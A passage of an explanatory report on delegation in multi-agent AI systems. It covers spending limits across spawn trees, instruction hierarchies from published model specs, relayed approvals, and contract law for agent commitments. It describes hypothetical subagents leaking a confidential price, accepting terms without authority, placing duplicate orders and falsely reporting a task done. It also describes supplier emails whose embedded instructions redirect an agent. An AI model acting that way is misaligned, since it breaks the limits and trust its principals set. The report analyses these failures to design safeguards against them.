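The proof compares each child with its parent and doesn't limit what several children can do together. If the parent starts three children when 0.7 is left, each could use 0.7 unless the software also adds up their use. Muruaga's suggested default of cutting the limit to 70% at each step doesn't fix this. If the manufacturer applied that rule to copies of its $10,000 limit, with three children per agent, each layer could spend 2.1 times as much as the one above. The whole tree could spend $167,710, which is less than $400,000 but almost 17 times what the manufacturer intended.

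The six limits also don't cap how much money an agent pays others. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker attempted three transfers under a limit of two, and the system blocked the third. Under the same limit, the manufacturer could still lose $20,000 if each transfer could be for $10,000.

Few of the evaluation's 3,154 test cases concern budgets. Most examine forbidden combinations of actions or actions unrelated to the task. Budgets come up in the 99 tests of delegation chains, which the system passed, and in a few of the attacks that Muruaga designed. Muruaga measured the system's speed on a single thread and didn't test it under parallel load, so the results give little evidence about what happens when several children spend at once.

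### What limits on the number of agents miss

Agent products mostly limit how many agents can run, which is simpler than tracking what they spend. According to the documentation of Anthropic and OpenAI, these were the defaults:

| Product and date of documentation | Layers below the first agent | Subagents at once | Total over a run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code (November 2026) | 3 | 20 | No limit |
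| Responses API, multi-agent mode (November 2026) | No fixed limit | 3 | No fixed limit |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 open threads | None listed |

Users can change these limits, which also have exceptions. In Claude Code, the limit of 20 doesn't apply to sessions that use an effort setting called ultracode. A finished subagent can also resume without being checked against the limit, so the number running can rise above 20. OpenAI lets developers raise its limit of three as high as they like. Its setting for capping tool calls doesn't work in multi-agent mode.

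A depth limit stops a chain of agents from growing forever and can remove the largest layer of a tree, but it doesn't restrict how many children each agent starts. OpenAI warns Codex users that a higher depth limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new agents.

A concurrency limit restricts how fast agents spend, but not their total spending. If each child finishes in a minute, a limit of 20 at once allows 1,200 children an hour. If each has its own copy of the $10,000 limit, together they could spend $12 million. An agent can create a large number of children without malfunctioning. Codex, for example, has an experimental feature that starts one worker for each row of a table, so a table with 1,000 rows leads to 1,000 workers, however few run at a time.

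Operating systems use similar limits against fork bombs, which are programs that keep starting copies of themselves until the computer can do nothing else. Linux can limit how many processes a user has at once and refuse to start more. This works because a process that has ended no longer takes up memory or processor time. The same kind of limit on agents protects a company's computers much better than its money, because an agent that has ended doesn't return what it spent.

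Products could easily add a limit on the total number of agents. With a maximum of 40 agents, each with a copy of the $10,000 limit, total spending could be at most $400,000 whatever the shape of the tree, which is still far too much. A shared token budget also limits the number of children indirectly, because each one uses tokens as soon as it starts. But it does little to protect the purchasing money, since an agent can place a $10,000 order with one short call. To protect that money, the manufacturer needs a ledger at the point where orders go out. With the Responses API, the manufacturer's own program runs the function that places orders, so it can reserve the money before it contacts a supplier.

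## Whose instructions a subagent follows

A ledger can stop a child agent from overspending regardless of what its model decides, but many of the manufacturer's other rules exist only as text. No checkpoint can reliably detect Supplier A's price once a negotiator has paraphrased it in an email, so keeping the price secret depends on whether the negotiator receives the rule and how much weight it gives that rule.

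### How models rank instructions

AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source, so that a customer can't cancel a company's rules just by asking. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command and sets it out in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave.

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, groups its guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The section on that value contains an updated chain of command (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy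 and in practice. Some clauses may still have changed or been dropped, so developers who rely on an older version's detailed rules should check them against the new one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, ranks instructions as follows, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Source | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override | Never help anyone build a biological weapon |
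| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a system message | Extra safeguards for users under 18 |
| Developer | The company whose program calls the model | Buy only from approved suppliers |
| User | The person using the program | Dana asks for 500 parts |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context alone can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | The model's own earlier messages, tool results and quoted text | A supplier's email asks for the other quotes |

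The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. If Dana asks for a part from a supplier that isn't on the approved list, the model should decline, because the developer outranks her. It should treat the request in the supplier's email as information about what the supplier wants.

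The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a similar order: Anthropic first, then operators (the companies that build on its models), then users. Claude should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer and give users slightly less latitude.

Both companies train their models on these documents, but the training doesn't always work. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of Claude's constitution, give a similar warning. Giving an instruction a high rank only makes a model more likely to follow it, but a checkpoint outside the model can refuse an action that breaks the instruction.

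### Where a parent agent stands

OpenAI's 2025 list has no separate level for a parent agent. In the parent's own conversation, the text it writes is a model's message and has no authority. When the harness passes that text to a child, it assigns the text a role, which determines how much authority the text has. If the text arrives as a user message, the child should give it the same weight as a request from Dana. If it arrives as a tool result, the child should ignore any instructions in it unless the developer has told the child to follow them.

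Anthropic says more explicitly that a Claude directing subagents acts as an operator, a user or both for each of them, and that anything they send back counts as information. If the purchasing agent tells the negotiator to write to Supplier B, the negotiator should treat this as an instruction, but if the negotiator reports back telling the purchasing agent to raise its budget, the purchasing agent should treat this as a suggestion. Even if Supplier B's agent is also a Claude, the negotiator owes it only honesty and consideration and needn't follow its instructions.

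Giving the parent the same rank as a person causes a problem when both instruct the child. In Claude Code, for example, a user can open a running child's transcript and type into it. Suppose Dana tells the negotiator not to contact Supplier C, and the purchasing agent, which hasn't seen her message, then tells it to contact C. Under OpenAI's rule, the later of two conflicting instructions at the same level wins, so the purchasing agent would overrule Dana, the person it works for.

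To get around this, Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of authority, followed by the company that runs the system, the parent agent, its subagents and finally the tools. They say the parent is not "an inherently trusted decision-maker". A harness could apply this by labelling the parent's messages as coming from the parent and telling the child that anything Dana writes herself outranks them.

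Even then, not everything in a parent's message should carry the parent's authority, because the message mixes the parent's decisions with material it has read. Suppose a supplier's email gives a new bank account for all invoices, and the purchasing agent copies that into the buyer's task. The sentence had no authority in the parent's context, but the buyer receives it as part of an instruction. Surapani and colleagues therefore want systems to keep one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. Here, the first record would connect the buyer to Dana, and the second would show that the account number came from an email. The system should check both before the buyer pays.

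### Permission to start a subagent

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists starting subagents among high-risk activities, alongside hacking, deception and acquiring resources. A model may start them only if the instructions that apply to it explicitly authorise this. The purchasing agent would therefore need permission from the manufacturer's developers or from Dana before it started a negotiator. As of June 2026, Codex starts subagents only on request, which fits this rule. A broad instruction to use helpers presumably counts as permission too, although the agent must still decide whether one of them should be a negotiator.

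When a model delegates, it must ensure that all its subagents, and their subagents, work "under the same scope" and respect any later changes, including requests to stop. The scope is an agreement between the user and the model on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause to ask. OpenAI suggests recording it in a form with fields such as the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope.

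### The same scope or a narrower one?

This seems to contradict the security researchers' advice that authority should narrow at each step. Taken literally, "the same scope" would let the price researcher email suppliers and place orders. If the harness copied the form for each child, every copy would include the $10,000 maximum. The price researcher could also start its own children, because the purchasing agent's scope allows that.

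OpenAI probably didn't intend any of this. The same passage asks for scopes that minimise breadth and access, and it compares this approach to least privilege and capability-based security. The two positions fit together if the scope that Dana agreed to is an outer limit, U, and each child receives a smaller working grant, G, inside it:

G(child) ⊆ U.

A child's grant should usually also fit inside its parent's. The buyer's right to pay invoices is an exception, because a trusted issuer grants it directly and the buyer's parent, the purchasing agent, never has it. This right therefore has to be checked against U instead of the parent's grant. If Dana never agreed to any payments, the issuer should refuse to grant it. The maximum cost has to be enforced separately, with a ledger that keeps the whole tree's total spending within the limit.

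An outer limit also helps decide who can answer a subagent's request for more access. If the researcher needs engineering drawings and Dana has already agreed to let the agents use them, the purchasing agent can grant access without asking her. Otherwise the request has to go to a person, because OpenAI lets only the original user or developer widen the scope, even if a wider one would serve the user better. Letting agents approve requests within the limit would reduce the number of prompts. OpenAI, too, warns that very narrow scopes can lead people to confirm everything automatically.

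The outer limit should be kept in one central record, as delegations are in Ibrahim and Li's design. A later change, such as Dana cutting the order to 300 parts, then applies to all the child agents at once.

People still disagree about whether a subagent should be able to take useful actions outside its own job. Suppose the price researcher finds an approved supplier with a discount that ends in ten minutes. It could order the parts if it had the same permissions as its parent, but with narrower permissions it has to report the offer and may lose the discount. Narrower permissions are better here, because the researcher doesn't know what the buyer has already ordered, and a duplicate order would probably cost more than a missed discount.

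### Why prohibitions should arrive whole

When an agent hands work to a subagent, it's safer to pass on too few permissions and too many prohibitions. The subagent can do without most of its parent's permissions, and if it lacks one it needs, the work stops and somebody can find out why. But if the handoff omits a prohibition, the subagent may do the forbidden thing while everything appears to work.

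Prohibitions are also safer to accept from an uncertain source. Anthropic wants Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with those that ask for more caution. In one example, text in the user's message claims to come from the operator and asks Claude not to curse. Claude can comply, because it would do the same if the user had asked. The negotiator can likewise accept a secrecy rule from any agent in the tree, but should be suspicious of a message that lifts one. A false restriction can still do damage, for instance by stopping the buyer from ever placing the order. A child should therefore report any restriction that prevents it from finishing its job.

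Sometimes a parent has to reword a prohibition to pass it on safely. For example, "Don't tell anyone that Supplier A charges $8 a part" reveals the price to a child that didn't know it. The parent can instead say "Don't disclose any supplier's prices," which gives the same protection without revealing the price.

### How a summary can drop the duty of secrecy

A sensible-looking summary can make a newly created negotiator leak Supplier A's price. Suppose Dana tells the purchasing agent that Supplier A charges $8 a part, that this price is confidential, and that the agent should look for better offers for future orders. The purchasing agent shortens this to "Ask Supplier B to beat $8 a part, which is what Supplier A charges". The negotiator, which hasn't been told that the price is confidential, quotes it to Supplier B.

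The negotiator followed every instruction it received, and the purchasing agent told no outsider the price, so a developer who tests the two agents separately may find nothing wrong with either. The purchasing agent left the secrecy rule out when it summarised the job for the negotiator. A parent agent summarising a job will tend to keep what helps the child complete it, and the secrecy rule doesn't help get a lower price. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the purchasing agent is at fault because it had to ensure that the negotiator worked under the same scope.

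In Claude Code, the manufacturer could put the rule in the project's instruction file, but some subagents start without that file. Anthropic reasons that most rules needn't reach these subagents, because the main conversation still has the file when it reads their results. That works for rules about the finished product, such as naming conventions in a program, because the parent can correct mistakes, but an email that breaks the rule will already have reached Supplier B by the time the parent reads the negotiator's report.

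The harness can deliver the rule more reliably. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code can add a fixed text to the system prompt of every fresh subagent, including those that other subagents start. Forks don't receive this text because they reuse the parent's prompt, so the manufacturer has to put the rule in the parent's prompt as well.

The manufacturer can also have a script run before every tool call in the session, whichever agent makes it. The script could block any email that contains "$8", but if B charges $9, it would miss "a dollar less than you charge", so it doesn't replace withholding A's price from the negotiator.

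A rule can drop out of a long conversation even without a handoff. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information. Claude Code similarly compacts a subagent's conversation as its context fills up. This shortening may remove a secrecy rule given in the first message, because the rule is among the oldest text and may seem irrelevant to the current step.

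### Measuring how often rules get lost

Even if a single handoff rarely drops a rule, the losses accumulate in a large tree. Suppose each handoff preserves the rule with probability p, independently of the others, and that an agent without the rule can't pass it on. After n handoffs, the chance that an agent has it is pⁿ. In the tree of 40 agents, every agent has the rule only if all 39 handoffs preserve it, which has probability p³⁹. The values of p below are illustrations, not measurements:

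| Chance that one handoff preserves the rule | Chance that an agent in the bottom layer has it | Chance that all 40 agents have it | Average number of agents without it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 99% | 97% | 68% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 86% | 14% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 73% | 2% | 9.3 |

If the harness delivers the rule directly to every agent, the number of layers no longer matters.

A developer could estimate p for a real system by giving a parent many jobs that include a prohibition and counting how often the parent passes the prohibition on to the child. The developer should also give the child the prohibition directly and count how often it obeys. Without this second test, the developer couldn't tell whether the parent had left the rule out or the child had ignored it. The harness can prevent omissions by adding the rule to the child's instructions as fixed text, but a child that ignores rules needs better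 training or a checkpoint.

A third test should leave out the rule, because a capable negotiator might guess that a competitor's price is confidential. Losing the rule would then do less harm than the table suggests.

General tests of instruction-following can miss this problem. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that tests models against as many of the Spec's statements as possible. A high score on such tests is good evidence that a model follows the instructions it receives, but the negotiator in the example would also score well, because it broke a rule it never received.

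### Approvals that one agent passes to another

A child may also receive a message that somebody has approved an action. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, no agent's message counts as the user's answer to a permission prompt or can change a child's permission settings or instruction files. A child otherwise treats its parent's messages as ordinary directions. For example, the purchasing agent can tell the buyer to order 400 parts instead of 500, but if the ordering tool requires approval, the message "Dana has approved this" doesn't count as her answer.

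A child's report carries no user authority either. When the report returns to the parent as the child's result, Claude Code adds a header that labels any instructions or claims of approval in it as only the child's words. Claude Code also scans the report for text that imitates its own messages and inserts a backslash so that the parent won't mistake the text for a real message. If the report mentions a setting that turns off permission checks, the scan adds a warning line. The scan doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, and the parent's later actions must still pass the usual permission checks.

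The rule about prompts protects better than the header because an agent can't answer a permission prompt by writing text, while the header is itself text and works only if the model heeds it. An approval rule that exists only in an agent's instructions has the same weakness. If the manufacturer tells the buyer to wait for a manager's approval but doesn't set up a prompt, the buyer has to decide whether to believe the purchasing agent's message that the manager has agreed.

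Under Claude's constitution, if text in a user's message is presented as coming from the operator and Claude can't verify it, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust. By the same reasoning, a relayed approval has no more authority than the agent that relays it. If a purchasing agent can't approve its own orders, its message that an order was approved is only evidence that an approval exists.

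An honest parent can also relay an approval inaccurately. If the manager approves 500 parts at no more than $8 each, the purchasing agent may shorten this to "the order is approved", omitting the conditions just as the secrecy rule was omitted. A signed approval from the company's approval service avoids this because the buyer can check exactly what the manager approved.

The buyer needs less proof for actions it can undo. It could save a draft order on the purchasing agent's word, but insist on proof before sending the order to Supplier A. If the purchasing agent reports that the manager said no, the buyer should wait without requiring proof, since a late order usually does less harm than an unauthorised one.

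## Contracts and promises: which duties bind a child

Dana can change the purchasing agent's instructions at any time, but she can't undo the manufacturer's promise to Supplier A. Supplier A is an outside party with its own claim, which remains even if every agent with a record of the promise has shut down.

### A notation for promises

Researchers on multi-agent systems worked out a formal account of promises long before language models could make any. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, treats a commitment as a relation between a debtor, who owes a result, a creditor, who is entitled to it, and a group whose rules settle disputes between them. Later versions add a condition, and many leave out the group:

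C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

If the condition holds, the debtor owes the creditor the result. The deal with Supplier A, at $8 a part, contains two commitments:

C(manufacturer, A, A delivers 500 parts, A receives $4,000)

C(A, manufacturer, the manufacturer orders 500 parts, A delivers them)

Six operations change a commitment:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
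| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins | The manufacturer promises to pay on delivery |
| Discharge | Whoever brings about the result | The debtor has kept the promise | A receives $4,000 |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws the promise | The manufacturer backs out |
| Release | Creditor or group | The debtor no longer owes the result | A lets the manufacturer off |
| Assign | Creditor | Somebody else becomes entitled to the result | A sells its claim to a bank |
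| Delegate | Debtor | Somebody else takes on the task | The manufacturer has the buyer pay |

Releasing and cancelling both end a commitment early. The manufacturer owes nothing if A releases it, but may be in breach if it cancels the commitment itself. Singh leaves the question of when a debtor may cancel to the group's rules.

### Handing the payment to the buyer

In Singh's 1999 version, delegation shifts the role of debtor to another agent. Later versions keep the original debtor responsible. In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009), a debtor that delegates remains committed unless it also cancels its own commitment.

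Singh, Chopra and Desai (2009) compare this to paying by cheque. The customer delegates the payment to a bank, and if the bank doesn't pay, the customer owes the money again. The purchase works the same way:

| Event | The manufacturer's duty to pay A | The buyer's task |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The purchasing agent agrees to the deal | Depends on delivery | None |
| A delivers the parts | Unconditional | None |
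| The purchasing agent hands the payment to the buyer | Pending | Active |
| The buyer's payment arrives | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Or the payment fails | Active again | Ended |

The purchasing agent has to keep track of the duty while it is pending. If the agent crosses the payment off its list as soon as it starts the buyer, nobody will notice if the payment fails.

Singh, Chopra and Desai also describe a full transfer, in which the first debtor drops out. For example, an airline may pass a passenger's ticket to another airline, which must then transport the passenger. Such a transfer requires the creditor's consent, because the new debtor may be less reliable. A has no reason to accept a subagent with no money in place of the manufacturer.

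The notation needs one adjustment for software. Delegating the payment would normally create a commitment from the buyer to A, but A can't collect a debt from a program. It is more accurate to write the buyer's task as

C(buyer, manufacturer, true, A receives $4,000),

where "true" means that nothing else has to happen first. The creditor is now the manufacturer, although A gets the money. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, allows for this with the example of a shipper that owes a merchant a delivery to the merchant's customer. The same essay points out that a corporation can make contracts as a single party even though it consists of many agents.

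### Who can call off the purchase

There are now two commitments, and different parties can release them. The manufacturer can release the buyer from its task, so the buyer should stop if Dana tells it to. Only A can release the manufacturer. If Dana stops the payment after A has delivered, the manufacturer still owes A $4,000.

Another child can't release either commitment. If the price researcher finds a cheaper part and tells the buyer to forget about A, the buyer should carry on or ask.

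Current models often mishandle attempts to cancel a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in simulated team chats. In each chat, the assistant had promised someone that it would do something, such as place an order, once a condition was met, and somebody later tried to cancel the promise. With no stated policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague with no right to cancel it told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Some of this was forgetting, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake, keeping the promise in 69% of runs after the person it was made to had cancelled it.

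A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel raised gpt-6.1-sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The policy did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises, because they tended to acknowledge the cancellation and then lose track of it. The people cancelling were colleagues and managers, so the results may not apply to messages between subagents. When the cancellation came from a bot, gpt-6.1-sol checked with the person concerned in 97% of runs, which suggests it might also question a price researcher.

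Messages can also cross. If A withdraws its offer while the manufacturer's acceptance is on its way, the two may honestly disagree about whether a deal exists. Chopra and Singh see no general reason to favour either side, so their method has the parties agree in advance which message takes priority.

### When software makes a contract

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law, covers contracts made by software. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 concerns "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. West Virginia's version of the section, published by its legislature as *Automated transaction*, lets two such programs form a contract even if no individual knew of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms.

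Section 9 of the Act connects the contract to a person or firm. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and the official commentary includes acts performed through the person's software, such as a computer ordering goods when stock runs low. An order from the buyer is therefore the manufacturer's order, just as if the purchasing agent or Dana had sent it.

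The Act applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show this. The Alabama version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Alabama Statutes* (2026), leaves the contract's terms to whatever law would otherwise apply. Section 14 removes the objection that no human was involved, but it doesn't settle what the contract requires or whether a mistake can undo it.

A 2005 United Nations convention has a similar rule for international contracts. Under article 12, a contract between automated systems isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed the systems' individual actions. The convention applies only in countries that have joined it.

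### A subagent is not a subagent in law

In agency law, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the agent's work for the principal. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If a manufacturer's human purchasing manager hired a careless negotiator, the manufacturer could hold the manager responsible.

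A software purchasing agent can't be legally responsible for anyone else's conduct. DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter, argues that agentic AI is an instrument of the user who deploys it, not a legal agent of the user or the developer. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, welcomes this argument and criticises scholars who assume that software called an "agent" must be one in law. On this view, the purchasing agent and its three children are all tools of the manufacturer, however many layers separate them from Dana.

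According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), the US appeals court held that the person who directs an AI agent to a password-protected website is responsible for the access. The case was about access to computers, so it only indirectly supports a similar rule for contracts.

The company behind the software can still be a legal agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. If the manufacturer bought negotiation as a service, it might therefore have a claim against the provider, but it would have no such claim against a negotiator it ran itself.

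### Which duties the manufacturer can hand over

In contract law, one party can do the work while another remains liable for it. Ibrahim and Li take their idea of delegation from it: a delegator passes a duty to a delegate, and the obligee, a third party, is entitled to the performance. For sales of goods in the US, section 2-210 of the Uniform Commercial Code usually lets a party perform through someone else, but the original party remains liable if the performance fails. Singh's later notation describes the same arrangement. The manufacturer would need A's agreement to escape liability.

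Some duties are personal. Under the same section, a party can't delegate a duty if the contract forbids it, or if the other side has a substantial interest in having the original party do the work or control it. A painter hired to paint a portrait normally can't send a substitute. Paying $4,000 isn't personal, because the money is worth the same to A whichever agent sends it.

Contracts with AI agents could easily contain personal duties that the agents overlook. Suppose A insists that Dana inspect the first batch because she knows the machine the parts go into. No agent can perform that inspection, and a child that reports it as done puts the manufacturer in breach. The same problem arises if a contract requires a human to review each order, or names the AI model that may process A's drawings. A subagent on a different model might then be unable to do the job lawfully, even with all of its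 parent's permissions.

### Responsibility along a chain of companies

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for longer chains, in which one agent hires another, which hires a third. Suppose the manufacturer's negotiator hires a translation company's agent for its letters to Osaka, and that agent hires a specialist in technical Japanese from another firm. The specialist gets a price wrong, and the manufacturer loses money.

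Under the proposal, liability follows the contracts. The manufacturer claims from the translation company, which can't excuse itself by blaming the specialist but can claim from the specialist. Checks follow the contracts too, so the translation company checks the specialist's work and passes signed evidence to the manufacturer, which checks both the translation and the evidence. An agent that accepts a job could also have to put up a deposit, which it may lose if a dispute goes against it.

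In a very long chain, nobody at the top can realistically check the agents at the bottom. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame, which would happen if Dana had to approve translations she couldn't read.

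The rule against blaming subcontractors is close to existing contract law and should work between companies. It achieves much less inside the manufacturer, because the buyer has nothing to pay compensation with and the manufacturer would be claiming from itself. The firebreak has a similar limit, because an agent can accept liability only if a company or insurer is able to cover it. The manufacturer's own child agents would therefore always have to stop and ask. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested the scheme.

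Companies also need to find out whom to claim from. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. The negotiator should therefore get the name of the company behind another agent before agreeing to anything.

### Two children each buy the 500 parts

Suppose two forks each find the unfinished purchase in their copied conversations and send A an order. Both orders are the manufacturer's acts. If A accepts both, the manufacturer has probably bought 1,000 parts for $8,000.

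Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers errors, mostly protects people. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software can sometimes undo the transaction if the software offered no chance to correct it. This doesn't cover the manufacturer, because its own software made the error. The manufacturer might still escape the second order if the companies had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a check for duplicates, and only A had failed to follow it.

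Otherwise the manufacturer has to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely excuses a party from its own error unless the other side had reason to know about it. Two identical orders a few seconds apart would give A a good reason to ask. If the second order came a week later from a customer that often reorders, A could reasonably ship the parts.

Order numbers can prevent most of this. In Chopra and Singh's system, repeating a promise in the same terms has no effect, and a party that wants a second deal must give it a different identifier. A can recognise the repeat if both forks use order number 812, but if each fork makes up a new number, A has good reason to believe there are two orders. The harness should therefore assign the number when the deal is made, before any forking.

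Chopra and Singh prove that once all messages have arrived, if a creditor believes that a commitment exists, the debtor does too. Their proof treats each party as one observer, but the manufacturer consists of several agents with separate conversations. These agents need a shared record, such as the one in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which lists an identifier, a version number, two named parties, a requested outcome and a current state for each delegation. A fork that checked such a record would see that the other fork had already taken on the order. Claiming the order has to be atomic, like reserving money, so that two forks cannot both claim it.

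### An exclusivity promise the negotiator never saw

Suppose Supplier A offered its low price because the purchasing agent promised to buy this type of part only from it for a year. The agent then starts a new negotiator, this time with authority to sign, and doesn't mention the promise. The negotiator agrees to buy the same type of part from Supplier B.

The negotiator's ignorance doesn't help the manufacturer. Liability for breach of contract doesn't normally depend on fault, and the manufacturer made the promise, whichever of its agents knew about it. Singh's essay likewise says that a commitment in the notation can exist whatever the agents believe. The contract with B is probably valid too, since B knew nothing about the exclusivity. The manufacturer then has to break one of its contracts and pay for the breach, or persuade one of the suppliers to release it.

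The manufacturer's staff may never have noticed the promise. A could have put the exclusivity clause in its standard terms, and under section 14 a contract can exist even if no person reviewed them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them. But a record helps the negotiator only if something checks it before the next deal.

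A program can check exclusivity more easily than secrecy, because it only has to compare the part type and supplier on an order with a list of exclusive deals. The manufacturer should run this check where orders and acceptances go out, so that it works even for a child that has no information about A.

### A confidential fact that only one child knows

Supplier B tells the negotiator, under a confidentiality agreement, that its parts overheat in closed cabinets. The buyer never hears about this and orders 200 of them for a closed cabinet. When the parts fail, the manufacturer demands a refund, and B replies that the manufacturer knew about the overheating.

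With human agents, B would have a strong argument. Under the Restatement, the law generally treats a principal as knowing any fact its agent knows that is material to the agent's duties. This doesn't cover facts that the agent must keep from the principal because of a duty to somebody else. That exception wouldn't apply here, because the agreement with B presumably forbids telling outsiders but doesn't forbid telling the manufacturer itself. It could apply to an outside translation company that had learned about the fault from another client.

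A program isn't a legal agent, so a court might not apply this rule directly, but it could reach the same result by treating the negotiator's conversation as one of the manufacturer's own records. The Uniform Commercial Code also treats an organisation as having notice of a fact from the time the person handling the transaction would have learned it if the organisation had reasonable routines for passing on important information. A manufacturer that gave the negotiator and the buyer no way to pass on a safety warning would have trouble showing that its routines were reasonable. Whether copies of an agent share knowledge because they are in some sense the same agent is a separate question.

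The manufacturer therefore has a duty to keep B's secret and a competing duty to act on what it knows. It can satisfy both by passing on a conclusion without the reason for it. The negotiator could mark B's part in the order database as unsuitable for closed cabinets, and the buyer would then avoid it without learning what B had disclosed.

Sometimes the manufacturer will want to prove that a child did not know something, for example if B suspects the manufacturer of using B's secrets to design a competing part. Law firms separate teams for similar reasons, but can't easily show what the teams talked about. A harness can log everything that entered a child's context, which would be better evidence. The log is much less convincing if the child could look up other agents' conversations.

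### A promise the negotiator had no authority to make

In the permissions table for the purchasing agent's children, the negotiator may discuss terms but not accept them. Suppose it writes to B anyway, "We accept. Please ship 1,000 parts." B buys $3,000 of copper to fill the order.

If the negotiator were human, a court would ask whether it had apparent authority. An unauthorised act can bind a principal if the other side reasonably believed the agent had authority, and that belief came from something the principal said or did. The negotiator's own claim to have authority isn't enough. B's case is much stronger if the manufacturer gave the negotiator a company email address and the title "purchasing", and honoured three earlier deals it had made. A private instruction not to accept terms wouldn't help the manufacturer, because B couldn't see it.

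Courts may use other rules for software, but a company probably can't disown what its program told a customer. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong information about fares. The claim was about misleading information, so the case doesn't show that a chatbot can bind a company to every contract it makes. B might similarly recover the cost of the copper even if a court found no contract for the parts.

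The manufacturer can reduce this risk by making the limit visible to B. The harness could add a fixed line to every email from the negotiator, stating that only a signed order from the buyer is binding. It would then be hard for B to claim that it reasonably relied on "We accept". A signed delegation token that lists the negotiator's powers would have the same effect if B's software checked it.

At the moment, the other side often can't see such limits. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports a discussion among bankers of this problem with shopping agents, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Until that changes, it seems fair that the company that deployed the agent should usually bear the loss, because it wrote the limits and could have disclosed them.

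### Should every child inherit every duty?

The simplest rule would give every child all of its parent's duties, and a fork already inherits nearly all of them. Under this rule, the negotiator would have known about the exclusivity deal. But two forks that inherited the same duty to buy parts would both buy them, and confidential details would spread to children that don't need them.

The alternative is to give each duty one named holder and forbid the other agents from doing anything that would prevent the holder from fulfilling it. If the buyer holds the duty to pay A, the negotiator doesn't have to pay, but it must not spend the $4,000 set aside for A.

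This works better for duties to act, because it is clear who has to do the work and who has to report a failure. For prohibitions, the two rules have nearly the same effect, because a ban has to bind every agent that could break it. Singh's 1999 paper similarly separates pledges, which are explicit promises that the debtor can delegate, from "oughts", which a member owes to the whole group and can't cancel or pass to anyone else. Keeping A's prices secret is best treated as an ought that comes with working for the manufacturer.

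| Duty to Supplier A | Who holds it | What the others must not do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Pay $4,000 for the 500 parts | Buyer | Pay the same invoice or spend the reserved money |
| Have Dana inspect the first batch | Dana | Report the inspection as done before she has done it |
| Buy this type of part only from A | Every agent that can place orders or accept terms | Not applicable |
| Keep A's prices secret | Every agent that can see them | Not applicable |

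The main objection to a single holder is that it may forget a promise. Without a stated policy, the models that Wei and colleagues tested dropped between 8% and 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, although some failures came from one task with missing information. A written record should help. When the models kept their own ledger of promises, four out of five models stopped carrying out cancelled promises. For gpt-6-luna, adding the ledger to the written policy raised accuracy from 49% to 83%.

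In those tests, one agent kept one ledger. In a spawn tree, the harness should keep the ledger outside any agent's conversation and let only the agent named as a duty's holder mark that duty as done. The parent also needs a way to take a duty back, because the buyer may stop before it has paid.

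## Are copies one agent or many? Identity and liability

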